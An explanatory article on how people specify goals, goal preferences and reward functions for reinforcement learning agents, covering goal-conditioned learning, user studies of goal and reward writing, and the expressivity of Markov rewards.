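# Goal specification and goal preference: telling an agent which end state is wanted

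## What a goal is and how it differs from a reward

Goal specification means telling an artificial agent which end state to bring about. A person can describe that state in words or in a formal language, or show it with a picture or a set of examples. In goal preference, a related practice, the person chooses between possible end states or between goals, and the agent estimates from those choices what the person wants. Both are alternatives to writing a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action so that the agent can try to maximise the total. Goals entered AI through automated planning in the 1950s. Rewards belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, and the formal study of preferences comes from decision theory.

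### One wish in five formats

Suppose a household robot has to move a suitcase from the bedroom to the hall. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the robot is, where the suitcase is, whether the gripper is closed, and whether the door is open. At each step the robot takes an action, such as rolling forward or closing the gripper, and the state changes, sometimes unpredictably, as when a wheel slips. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state.

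A reward function for this task might give 10 points for the suitcase arriving in the hall and take away one point for every step. A goal condition is simpler. It is a test that a state passes or fails, such as "the suitcase is in the hall". The states that pass are the target states, and there are usually a great many. In this example, the suitcase can stand upright or lie on its side, by the front door or at the foot of the stairs, and the lights can be on or off.

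The owner of the suitcase could convey the same wish in at least five ways.

| Format | What the person supplies | What the agent learns from it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal condition | "The suitcase is in the hall" | Which states pass and which fail | Which passing state is best, and what to do if none is reachable |
| Example image | A photograph of the suitcase in the hall | One state that passes, in full detail | Which details matter: only the suitcase, or also the coat on the hook |
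| Choice between two end states | "By the front door rather than by the stairs" | Which of the two states the person would rather have | How much better it is, and whether either is good enough |
| Trajectory comparison | Two recordings of the robot at work, and a pick between them | Which stretch of behaviour the person likes better | Whether the end state, the route or the speed decided the matter |
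| Reward table | 10 for arrival, −1 per step, −5 per bump into furniture | How to trade time against bumps | Whether the numbers match what the person wants |

The reward table gives the agent the most information, but the person also has to specify the most. For example, a short route might take four steps with one bump, and a long route eight steps with none. Without discounting, the short route scores 10 − 4 − 5 = 1 and the long one scores 10 − 8 = 2, so the robot takes the long route. If the owner had written −3 for a bump instead of −5, the short route would score 3 and the robot would hit the furniture. Few owners could say in advance whether they meant −3 or −5.

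Choosing between two end states gives different evidence from choosing between two trajectories, though the person picks one of two options in both cases. If the robot scraped the wall and left the suitcase by the stairs in the first recording, the owner's choice of the second does not show which fault they minded. A choice between two photographs of the hall would show whether they minded the suitcase being by the stairs, but not how the robot should drive.

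### Turning a goal into a reward

Most reinforcement learning algorithms work on numbers, so a goal condition needs converting before they can use it. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of where rewards come from, give the standard conversion. For a state s and a goal g,

R(s, g) = 1 if s accomplishes g, and 0 otherwise.

The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. Discounting means multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

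If γ is 0.9 and the task ends when the suitcase arrives, reaching the hall in five steps is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and reaching it in eight is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Never reaching it is worth 0. The robot therefore hurries. The goal condition doesn't mention time, so this preference for speed comes entirely from the discount factor a programmer chose.

The same arithmetic makes learning slow to start. Every trajectory that fails scores 0, whether the robot dragged the suitcase to the threshold of the hall or spun in circles beside the bed. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If all estimates start at 0, they stay there until the robot first succeeds by luck. If the algorithm moves its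 estimates halfway each time, that success raises the estimate for the last action before arrival from 0 to 0.5, because Q-learning doesn't discount the reward of the current step. The second success along the same path raises the estimate for the action before that one from 0 to 0.225, half of 0.9 × 0.5. The nonzero estimates spread backwards from the hall by roughly one step per success.

A common remedy is to reward closeness to the goal. Yu and colleagues write this as R(s, g) = −d(φ(s), ψ(g)), where φ and ψ turn the state and the goal into points in a common space and d measures the distance between them. This distance can be spatial or temporal. Spatial distance compares the two states directly, for instance in metres, so it would rate a suitcase pressed against the bedroom wall as close to its goal in the hall, which may be half a metre away on the other side. Temporal distance estimates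 the number of steps still needed, so it would rate the same position as poor, because the robot has to back out and go through the door. A programmer usually has to train a model to estimate temporal distance, but can measure spatial distance without one.

### "All else being equal"

The 1-or-0 reward treats all target states as equally good, apart from how soon the agent reaches them, and all other states as equally bad. People who state a goal rarely mean that. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) gives the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it has bananas still differ in how long it took to get them, how many it has, how good they are, and whether it slipped on a peel along the way. Some outcomes with bananas are worse than some without. A planner that considers only whether the monkey gets bananas can therefore make a bad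 choice, and anyone who judges that choice only by whether it achieves the goal will find no fault with it.

Their alternative defines a goal through preferences. It divides the description of an outcome into whether a proposition holds and everything else. The proposition is a goal if, for every fixed value of everything else, the outcome in which it holds is at least as good as the outcome in which it fails. It is a strict goal if the outcome in which it holds is also strictly better in at least one case. Applied to the suitcase, the definition ranks "suitcase in the hall, vase intact" at or above "suitcase in the bedroom, vase intact". It does not rank "suitcase in the hall, vase broken" against "suitcase in the bedroom, vase intact", because the vase differs too. The problem of side effects arises in exactly these unranked comparisons.

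What counts as "all else" also depends on how one describes the world. Wellman and Doyle imagine someone who prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain and prefers not to wear one otherwise. If the description has separate entries for wearing the coat and being in the rain, wearing the coat is not a goal, because the preference changes with the weather. Another description could replace the rain entry with two others, "coat on and not in the rain" and "coat off and not in the rain". With both of these held fixed, the coat can change only when both are false, which means only in the rain. The person always prefers the coat there, so wearing it becomes a goal even though their preferences have not changed. One repair is to build the condition into the goal ("if I am out in the rain, I am wearing a raincoat"), and another is to state the more basic wish behind it ("I am dry").

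A set of goals can also leave some outcomes unranked. Suppose the owner wants the suitcase in the hall and the bedroom door shut. With everything else fixed, there are four outcomes. The one with both goals met ranks first and the one with neither ranks last, but the two in the middle have no order between them, so a robot that can manage only one task has no guidance about which to do. The robot also cannot safely split a compound goal into parts, because a traveller may want both shoes of a pair in the suitcase and still prefer packing neither to packing one.

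Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals alone are an inadequate basis for rational action, but they still defend using them. A full utility function, which scores every possible outcome, takes a lot of computation to use. A goal narrows the search and gives the agent a stopping test it can check immediately. For example, the robot can look to see whether the suitcase is in the hall.

An outcome can be defined as either a final state or an entire history, and the choice affects what a goal can cover. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) uses histories, defining a goal as a preference order over probability distributions of whole experiences, meaning sequences of actions and observations. For someone who only wants to get to the park, all routes there are equivalent. If that person also wants a coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café differ from those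 that do not, even though they all end in the same place. A goal condition on the final position cannot distinguish between them. The person has to include the coffee in the description of the end state ("at the park, with a coffee") or describe more than the end state.

### From planning to goal-conditioned policies

The oldest systems in this line of work had no rewards. Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) described the General Problem Solver, an attempt at one program that could work on problems from many areas. *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a summary from the University of Texas at Austin, describes the program as having a start state, a goal state, a set of operators that change states, and a table linking each kind of difference to the operators that might reduce it. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference and looks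 up an operator, a procedure called means-ends analysis. If the goal is to move a suitcase, the difference is its location and the relevant operator is carrying. Carrying it requires gripping the handle, so gripping the handle becomes a subgoal, and the program repeats the comparison for that subgoal.

Planning of this kind requires someone to tell the program what each operator does. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Leslie Kaelbling, 1993) brought explicit goals into learning, where the agent must discover the effects of its actions itself. The paper considers goals that change over time, as they do for a delivery robot that gets a new destination every few minutes. An agent trained by Q-learning on one fixed reward function has to learn again for each destination. Kaelbling's algorithm, DG-learning, replaces the reward function with an explicit goal. It estimates DG(s, a, g), the expected number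 of steps to get from state s to goal g when the agent starts with action a and acts optimally afterwards. The estimate is 0 if s is already g. Otherwise it is 1 plus the expected value of the smallest estimate over actions in the next state. Given the current state and the goal, the policy picks the action with the lowest estimate.

Because the goal is another input, an agent can use one step of experience to learn about many goals. A robot that strays into the kitchen while heading for the hall has learned something about reaching the kitchen, and DG-learning can update its estimates for every possible goal after each action. Kaelbling reports in a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, that with this updating the method learned to reach changing goals with an order of magnitude less data than Q-learning. However, it needs more memory, because the table has an entry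 for every combination of state, action and goal. A world with 1,000 states and four actions takes four million entries, compared with 4,000 for Q-learning. The companion paper reduces the memory needed by steering towards landmarks. That version ran more than three times as fast and learned more quickly at first, but it settled on somewhat longer paths.

Neural networks later replaced the tables, and the field became known as goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. It trains a goal-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes the goal as an input and so can pursue many goals. The survey *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhu and Zhang, 2022) contrasts this with the standard setting, in which a policy depends only on states or observations. *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning* (2025) explains goal-conditioning as people describing to the agent what they want it to achieve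 in each episode. Users can also indicate a new task visually, as in *Actionable Models*, a framework for robots that learn from previously collected data.

### Where surveys of human feedback place goals

Researchers who classify the ways people can teach an agent disagree about where goals belong. Yu and colleagues give them equal standing with two other sources of a learned reward. Learning from demonstrations infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, learning from goals derives it from specified goal states, and learning from preferences extracts it from comparisons between stretches of trajectory. Comparisons are usually assumed to follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person picks one trajectory grows with its total reward. If the totals are 2 and 1, the person picks the first with probability e²/(e² + e¹), about 73%. Yu and colleagues also judge that comparisons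 often take less effort to collect than demonstrations or goal states. For example, when training a language model, judging two answers is much less work than writing an ideal answer to every request. That argument is weaker for the suitcase, because its owner can name the hall in a second but would need minutes to watch two recordings.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives goals a smaller role. It sorts feedback by six attributes, including how many items the person judges at once and whether an item is a single step, a segment or a whole episode. Because the survey concentrates on feedback given while the agent is learning, it classes examples of goal states as "initializations", which are supplied beforehand and refined later. It counts labels of success or failure on finished attempts as critique. It also covers comparisons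 between single states, which researchers considered in early work before comparisons of segments became the norm. It cites a study by Sumers and colleagues that compared instructions with descriptions of the desired outcome and found that instructions tend to work better when the agent has little autonomy, and descriptions when it has a lot.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reviews 141 papers and identifies nine dimensions of human feedback. One separates feedback on something the person has observed from feedback on something hypothetical, and a goal state that the agent should have reached counts as hypothetical. Someone who states a goal can therefore ask for a state that the agent has never visited, which they can't do by comparing recordings of what it has already done. Another dimension separates absolute feedback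 from relative feedback. In the paper's running example, the owner of a household robot might say that they like the new placement of the pillows much better than the last one. This remark is a goal preference because it compares two states. None of the three surveys has a separate category for goal preferences, which may be one reason why studies of them are scattered.

### The form of a goal and its meaning

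These classifications depend on when two messages express the same goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. They argue that in reinforcement learning, reward numbers are form, and the meaning is the preference over policies that the whole reward function produces. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. If a robot's reward for delivering a suitcase changes from 1 to 50, every value is multiplied by 50 but the order of policies doesn't change, so the goal is the same.

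Two reward schemes for the same goal can rank some routes differently. Suppose one programmer gives the robot a reward of 1 on arrival, with a discount of 0.9 per step, and another gives it a reward of −1 for every step until arrival, with no discount. Both schemes rank a five-step route above an eight-step route, since 0.59 is greater than 0.43 and −5 is greater than −8. Now add a shortcut through a side door that is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. The shortcut takes one step if the door is unlocked and ten if it is locked. It averages 5.5 steps, so the second scheme ranks it below the certain five-step route, but the first scheme values it at about 0.62 and ranks it above. Both schemes are reasonable translations of "the suitcase is in the hall", but they treat risk differently, and the owner expressed no view on risk. Reinforcement learning commonly assumes that some reward function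 can capture any goal, which is known as the reward hypothesis. Even where that holds, someone has to choose the function, and the choice can add preferences that the goal condition did not contain.

Abel and Ho also discuss changes of form that reliably preserve meaning. A runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours might set a daily goal of beating yesterday's time. If improving earns a reward and getting slower carries no penalty, the best strategy is to slow down and improve again repeatedly. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that intermediate rewards don't change the best strategy if each reward is the difference in score between successive states, so that a step back loses what the step forward gained.

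Combining goals also requires care. In another of Abel and Ho's examples, a rat knows the best path to a big cheese and a small blue one, and the best path to the same big cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the two paths, it may go straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals before planning. A person who wants several things from an agent is therefore better off stating them together than training a behaviour for each and blending the results.

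The way a goal is expressed matters even when its meaning stays roughly the same. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean nearly the same thing for most people, but Abel and Ho point out that the second is probably easier to plan from. The planner can start with a single dish, whereas with the first goal it might start listing all the restaurants to avoid.

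## How untrained people state goals and rewards

AI researchers often assume that people without training find goals easier to state than reward functions. Few people would describe what they want as a table of points when they could say "the suitcase is in the hall". Two groups have collected relevant evidence. One showed people a robot's behaviour and had them write a goal and a reward function that would produce it. The other let people invent their own objectives, in the form of games, and examined what those objectives consisted of.

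### Facts against scores

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, built three small simulated tasks. In the navigation task, a robot picks up a suitcase and drops it off elsewhere in a workspace. In the tabletop task, a robot stacks blocks. In the driving task, a self-driving car collects a passenger, delivers them and charges its battery so that it can finish the job. Each task was deterministic and had six or seven facts that could be true or false, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, including one that ended the task.

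The researchers recruited 30 people online. Half wrote specifications, and the other half predicted behaviour from specifications the researchers supplied. Everyone worked on all three tasks in both formats, which gave 45 answers per format in each half. Of the 30 participants, 21 had never taken an AI course. But among the 15 who wrote specifications, five had taken one and one claimed to be an expert, so "untrained" is only roughly right.

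The survey used the words "facts" and "scores" instead of "goal" and "reward function". To state a goal, participants listed the facts that the robot should achieve. To state a reward function, they filled in a table with a cell for every pair of a fact and an action. At each step, the robot earned the scores for its action under all the facts that were true at the time. In the example that participants saw beforehand, ending the task while holding the suitcase earned 50 points. With six facts and five actions, the table had 30 cells, so filling it in took many more decisions than listing facts.

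In the test, participants watched a video of the robot at work and wrote facts or scores that would make it behave that way. Rani and colleagues compared each list of facts with the correct list. They accepted extra facts that were true at the end of the video, but a missing fact made the answer wrong. For each score table, they ran value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the best policy for a given reward function, and checked whether the resulting trajectory matched the video.

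| Version of the study | People | Answers per format | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos that show facts becoming false | 5 | 15 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Suitcase task only, scores for facts without actions | 15 | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

People stated rewards correctly more often than goals, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The marking was somewhat more lenient for rewards, because a score table passed even if other trajectories would have earned as much as the one in the video. By the paper's formal definition, a table full of zeros is correct for any video, since it makes all trajectories equally good. But only four of the 45 score tables passed while leaving several trajectories tied for best. If those four are counted as wrong, 37.8% of the rewards are still correct, about twice the figure for goals.

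### Facts that hold only on the way

The typical mistake with goals was to list something that happened during the video but was no longer true at the end. Suppose a participant watches a robot grip a suitcase in the bedroom, carry it to the hall and put it down. They write "the robot is holding the suitcase" and "the suitcase is on the hall floor", because they saw both. A goal condition requires all its facts to be true in the same state, but the robot can't be holding the suitcase after putting it down, so the planner can't find a plan. If the second fact were the looser "the suitcase is in the hall", the planner could find a plan, but it would end with the robot still holding the suitcase.

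The same way of thinking does less harm in a score table, which can give points for a step along the way as well as for the ending. Suppose the owner gives 10 points for moving to the hall while holding the suitcase and 60 for ending the task once the suitcase is on the hall floor, with a discount factor of 0.9. A robot that starts in the bedroom with the suitcase in its gripper can earn 10 points for the move, put the suitcase down, and then earn 60 for ending the task, which is worth 10 + 0.81 × 60 = 58.6. It could also carry the suitcase back and forth forever and collect 10 points on every second step, but that is worth only 10/(1 − 0.81), or about 52.6, so it finishes the job. If the owner had written 50 instead of 60, finishing would be worth only 50.5, and the robot would carry the suitcase back and forth forever. Rani and colleagues note that the agents in their tasks couldn't get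 stuck in loops, so their participants ran no risk of this error.

The paper contradicts itself about what went wrong with the goals. In the table of main results, the researchers attribute all the incorrect answers, for goals and rewards alike, to participants giving only a subset of what was needed. In the text, they write that 75% of the wrong goals contained added incorrect facts and that "0.027%" left facts out. The second figure can't be a percentage of 37 wrong answers. They probably meant the fraction 0.027, which is one answer in 37.

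The text's explanation, that people listed facts that were no longer true, is more believable than the label's, that they left facts out. For the first follow-up, the researchers added animations to the videos to show when a fact became false, and 11 of 15 goals were then correct, compared with 8 of 45 before. That improvement would be hard to explain if people had been leaving facts out.

The second follow-up is harder to interpret. Participants did only the suitcase task and scored each fact without reference to actions. Goals and rewards were correct about equally often, and Rani and colleagues conclude that the actions in the original table had helped people to write rewards. Yet a larger share of the rewards was correct without actions than with them. Rewards lost their lead because goals improved even more, which may be partly because the blocks and car tasks were left out.

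### Liking goals and getting them wrong

Participants clearly preferred goals to rewards. Of the 15 who wrote specifications, 13 found goals easier and 11 found them more intuitive. They took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 seconds to write a reward table. On a workload questionnaire, they rated the mental demand of goals at 9.4 out of 20 and of rewards at 12.7. In a pilot with three people who thought aloud, one comment on the goal interface was "The task was super easy", and one on the score table was "I'm very bad at this".

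The questionnaire also has an item on performance, which averaged 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for rewards. If a higher number means better performance, as the even higher scores on the easier prediction task suggest, people felt more successful with goals, the format in which they made more mistakes. A designer who asked these users which interface they liked would have picked goals, even though 82% of the answers in that format were wrong.

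The prediction task showed almost no difference between goals and rewards. Participants read a list of facts or a score table and chose which of three videos matched it. They chose correctly 93.3% of the time for goals and 91.1% for rewards, a gap of one answer out of 45. Mental demand and time did not differ significantly, though 13 of the 15 participants again said that goals were easier. Because accuracy was so high, the tasks were too easy to show which format people understand better. Participants in one group rarely wrote a correct goal, but those in the other nearly always recognised what a correct goal would lead to. An interface might therefore show users a preview of the behaviour their goal implies and let them revise it.

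Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the samples are small. The statistical tests on workload and time treat the 45 answers as independent, but they come from only 15 people, and someone who misunderstood the list of facts in one task probably misunderstood it in the others. In the first follow-up, goals led rewards by one answer from a group of five people. A standard 95% confidence interval around 10 correct answers out of 15 runs from about 42% to 85%, so the equal scores in the second follow-up are compatible with a large difference in either direction. The study gives reasonable evidence that people confuse what happens with what should be true at the end, and that showing them the difference helps, but it doesn't establish that people are equally good at writing goals and rewards.

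The tasks also left out much of what makes specification hard. Omissions are the usual problem with requests to software agents, but participants could hardly forget a relevant fact because all of them were on the screen. Participants were also inferring somebody else's objective from a video, not stating a goal of their own. Someone who has just watched a robot pick up a suitcase has a reason to mention the picking up, while an owner who simply wants the suitcase in the hall may never think of it.

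Even reinforcement learning experts write reward functions that contain oversights and inaccuracies, according to Rani and colleagues, who cite *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, a 2023 paper by Serena Booth and others. The paper's subtitle names the faults as overfitting and invalid task specifications. An engineer can overfit a reward function by adjusting the numbers until one particular agent learns well from them, without checking that they still describe the task.

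### Ninety-eight games in a simulated bedroom

People describe objectives differently when the objectives are their own. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) put adults in a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks, a bin and furniture, and asked each to invent a single-player game. Participants could move around, pick things up, throw them and open drawers. They described their game in everyday English, with separate boxes for setting up the room, playing and scoring, and could then play and revise it. After removing duplicates, unclear descriptions and games that broke the rules, the researchers had 98 games.

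The researchers translated every game by hand into a formal language they had adapted from PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL problem must have a goal, and preferences about how to reach it are optional. Davidson, Gureckis and Lake (2022), in *Creativity, Compositionality, and Common Sense in Human Goal Generation*, the first report on these games, point out that games reverse this. Every program in their language must contain conditions on the play and a scoring rule, but it need not specify how the room is prepared or how the game ends.

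A condition on the play is either an "at-end" condition or a "then" condition. An "at-end" condition tests the final state, as a goal condition does. A "then" condition describes a sequence, in which "once" means that something is true in a single state and "hold" means that it is true in every state until the next part begins.

One participant wanted players to throw a dodgeball into the bin. Each success earned a point, and the player lost a point for every five throws. The complete program amounts to this:

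| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Preparation | None |
| Successful throw | Once: the player holds a dodgeball. Hold: the ball is moving and the player is not holding it. Once: the ball is still and inside the bin. |
| Attempt | Once: the player holds a dodgeball. Hold: the ball is moving and the player is not holding it. Once: the ball is still. |
| End of the game | None given, so the player decides when to stop |
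| Score | Number of successful throws minus one fifth of the number of attempts |

A player who makes ten throws and lands four gets 4 − 10/5 = 2 points, and anyone who lands more than one throw in five gains points by continuing to play. A test of the final state could not replace this program, because a ball in the bin does not show whether the player threw it or placed it there, how far away they stood, or how often they missed.

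Even a translation this careful changes the scoring. Someone who lands all of their first four throws has 3.2 points under the program, which deducts a fifth of a point per throw. The participant's own words suggest 4 points, with the first deduction after the fifth throw. Davidson and colleagues accept that their translations probably lose some detail. As a check, they ran the programs on recordings of people playing in the room. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one part of their own program and 56 satisfied all of it. Some of the others may have failed at their own game, so an unsatisfied program doesn't necessarily mean the translation was wrong.

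Other games were about an end state. One participant asked for a tower made of as many of the available pieces as possible, with a point for each level. The program for this game uses an "at-end" condition because the stacking order doesn't matter. A pass-or-fail test would not be enough, since a six-level tower scores higher than a three-level one.

### How often the manner of play mattered

All 98 games had a scoring system, but the instructions required one, so this isn't evidence that people add numbers to their goals unprompted. Davidson and colleagues justified the requirement by saying that any goal can have a score, even if it's only a point for achieving it. In their 2024 paper, they don't report how many games specified an end state, a manner of play or both, but other figures allow a rough estimate.

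According to the 2022 report, most games included some throwing, and a throw takes a sequence to describe. The most common recurring structure that the researchers extracted from the programs, with 62 occurrences, was an object in motion that the player is not holding. The researchers also chose nine typical conditions to cover the range of what participants wrote. Six are sequences, and the other three test only the final state, involving an object in a closed drawer, a watch on a shelf and a copy of a building. This proportion is only a hint, because the nine were chosen for coverage. Still, all the evidence suggests that most of the games depended on how the player got to the result.

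Fewer than half of the participants said exactly when play stops in their game, for instance after five throws. This is separate from whether the game has a target state. The result shows that many people can state an objective in detail without thinking about when to stop, which an agent working through a task alone needs to know.

### A model that invents games

If programs capture what people's goals are like, a computer should be able to write new programs that people recognise as plausible goals. Davidson and colleagues built a model, the Goal Program Generator, to do this. It scores a game g with a fitness function, f(g) = θ · φ(g), where φ(g) is a list of 89 measurements of the game's program and θ is the list of weights the model learns for them. The measurements include the program's length, whether it contains redundant conditions, and whether anyone in the recordings ever achieved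 what it specifies.

To learn the weights, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by replacing a random part with a randomly generated one. They then adjusted the weights to make the real game score higher than its copies. An evolutionary search then generated new programs. It kept 2,000 slots, each for a different combination of ingredients, such as two kinds of throwing plus some preparation of the room. A mutated program entered a slot if the slot was empty or held a lower-scoring program. The human games filled only 47 slots, so most of the generated games combined ingredients in ways no participant had chosen.

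A hundred new participants then rated 90 games without knowing where they came from. Thirty were human games, thirty were generated games from the same slots ("matched"), and thirty were generated games from slots without a human game ("unmatched"). These are the average ratings on scales from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
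| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

Davidson and colleagues found no significant difference between human and matched games on any of the seven qualities they asked about, but their method would tend to hide a difference if there was one. The judges agreed with one another only slightly, and they rated even the human games below 3, the point labelled "moderately human-like". They also read descriptions that GPT-4 had produced from the programs, even for the human games, so any personal quality in the original wording was lost.

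The lower ratings for unmatched games are more informative about human goals. Each condition in these games usually made sense alone, but the parts were often unrelated, as in a game that combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks. People's own games tended to reuse the same objects in the preparation, play and scoring. The researchers had to add measurements of this coherence to the fitness function. Without them, the share of generated games in which participants had achieved each part in at least one recording fell from 76% to 61%. Removing the measurements of physical feasibility lowered it to 29%. The goals people actually have are thus a small and orderly subset of those a formal language can express, which helps an agent that has to infer a goal from incomplete evidence.

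### Errands and play

Games may be a special case, even though they seem to count against the idea that people naturally think in end states. Davidson, Gureckis and Lake describe research by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, who watched children pursue the same goals in play and outside it. In play, the children went to extra trouble that they avoided when they just wanted the result. Someone who wants a ball in the bin because the floor is untidy will drop it in from above. The rule about throwing it from a metre away exists to make the activity worth doing. A collection of games therefore overstates how much people care about the way an ordinary errand gets done.

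The study by Rani and colleagues leans the same way for a different reason, since its participants had to describe a video of a process. Neither experiment asked people to say in their own words what they would like a robot to do around the house. In the survey, people preferred goals, and goals took less time, which fits the view that an end state is the convenient form for errands. The throwing games show that this form fails for objectives in which the activity is the point. Many everyday wishes fall between the two. Davidson and colleagues give the example of someone in a rented flat who wants to turn on the light without bumping into anything, which combines an end state with a condition on how to reach it. Other wishes, like "I want to do well in school", have no obvious translation into a program.

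Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising future reward is also an insufficient definition of a goal for people who specify goals to machines. The game language is a practical compromise because it lets the writer say when each fact has to be true. If a player puts the bin on the bed and the balls on the desk before starting, the player can mark the bin's position as fixed throughout the game and the balls' positions as free to change. The survey's list of facts had no such distinction. A participant who thought it mattered that the robot held the suitcase could only enter this as part of the final state, where it made the goal impossible. Separate places for "on the way", "throughout" and "at the end" would have let the participant write down everything they saw and still give the robot a goal it could reach.

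## What a reward can express and what a goal can express

Even when a person specifies a task without error, the format they use may be unable to express what they want. Which wishes a format can express is a mathematical question, and for rewards the traditional answer is all of them. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, traces this answer to Richard Sutton, who proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count this reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, made the bolder claim that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence.

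The best defence of the hypothesis comes from decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, there is a utility function u that gives each outcome a number, and the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Now let the outcomes be entire histories. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that a reward follows immediately. The agent earns, for each step, the change in utility that the step brings:

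r(step; history so far) = u(history including the step) − u(history so far).

If the robot's history is worth 0 at the start, 4 when the suitcase reaches the landing and 10 when it reaches the hall, the rewards are 4 and 6, which add up to 10. The total always equals the utility of the history, whatever the owner cares about in it.

When the reward for a step depends on everything that came before, computing it can take a complete memory of the past. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning instead assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Most of the dispute is about whether Markov rewards are enough.

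### Three forms of a task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice knows the environment completely and has to choose a Markov reward that makes Bob pursue the task she has in mind. Her task can take three forms.

| Form of the task | What Alice decides | When a reward expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | Which policies are good enough | Every acceptable policy has a higher value than every other policy |
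| Order of policies | Which policies are better than which, with gaps allowed | The values put the policies in that order |
| Order of trajectories | Which stretches of behaviour of a fixed length are better than which | The total rewards put the trajectories in that order |

An ordering of trajectories can include a fallback, such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty. The main theorem is that for each of the three forms, there is an environment with a task that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho restated this informally in 2026 as the stronger claim that every finite environment has a set of policies that no Markov reward expresses. That is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others always works.

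Some of the failures are close to technicalities. Alice might insist on what Bob would do in a room he never enters, but no reward can distinguish two policies that differ only there. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, because the two policies produce the same history. Other failures involve wishes a person could easily have. On a grid where the state is the agent's position, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" if any of the four directions will do.

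### A different chore in each room

A smaller example of the same problem has a short proof. Suppose a robot alternates between the bedroom and the hall, spending one step in each, whatever it does there. In each room it can vacuum (A) or dust (B). The owner wants it to settle on a different chore for each room. Of the four deterministic policies, AB (vacuum the bedroom, dust the hall) and BA are acceptable, while AA and BB are not.

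A Markov reward here consists of four numbers: f(A) and f(B) for the chores in the bedroom, and g(A) and g(B) for those in the hall. A robot that does X in the bedroom and Y in the hall earns f(X), then γg(Y), then γ²f(X), and so on. Starting from the bedroom, the policy's value is

V(XY) = [f(X) + γg(Y)] / (1 − γ²).

Each room contributes its own term, so the two acceptable policies together contain the same four terms as the two unacceptable ones:

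V(AB) + V(BA) = [f(A) + f(B) + γg(A) + γg(B)] / (1 − γ²) = V(AA) + V(BB).

If AB and BA were both worth more than AA and BB, the left side would be larger than the right. The sides are equal, so no choice of the four numbers works. For instance, rewarding vacuuming in the bedroom and dusting in the hall makes AB the best policy but BA the worst. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor, or how actions move the agent between the two states, doesn't help either.

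It helps to add memory, because if the state includes the robot's previous chore as well as the room, the reward can be 1 whenever the new chore differs from the previous one. With γ = 0.9, AB and BA then each get a total discounted reward of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, and AA and BB get 0. The equation no longer applies, because the reward for dusting the hall depends on what the robot did in the bedroom.

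This repair enlarges the state space from two states to five, one for the start and four that pair each room with each of two remembered chores. A task that depends on the last ten chores can need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of each room. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for concentrating on Markov rewards.

### How often Markov rewards fail

Alice doesn't have to look for such proofs by hand. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weights depend on how often and how early the policy takes each action in each state. "AB is better than AA" is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A standard solver can find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist. For a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues need to compare each one only with the unacceptable policies that differ from it in a single state, which keeps the computation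 manageable. If every reward must be 0 or 1, however, finding rewards that match an order of policies is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

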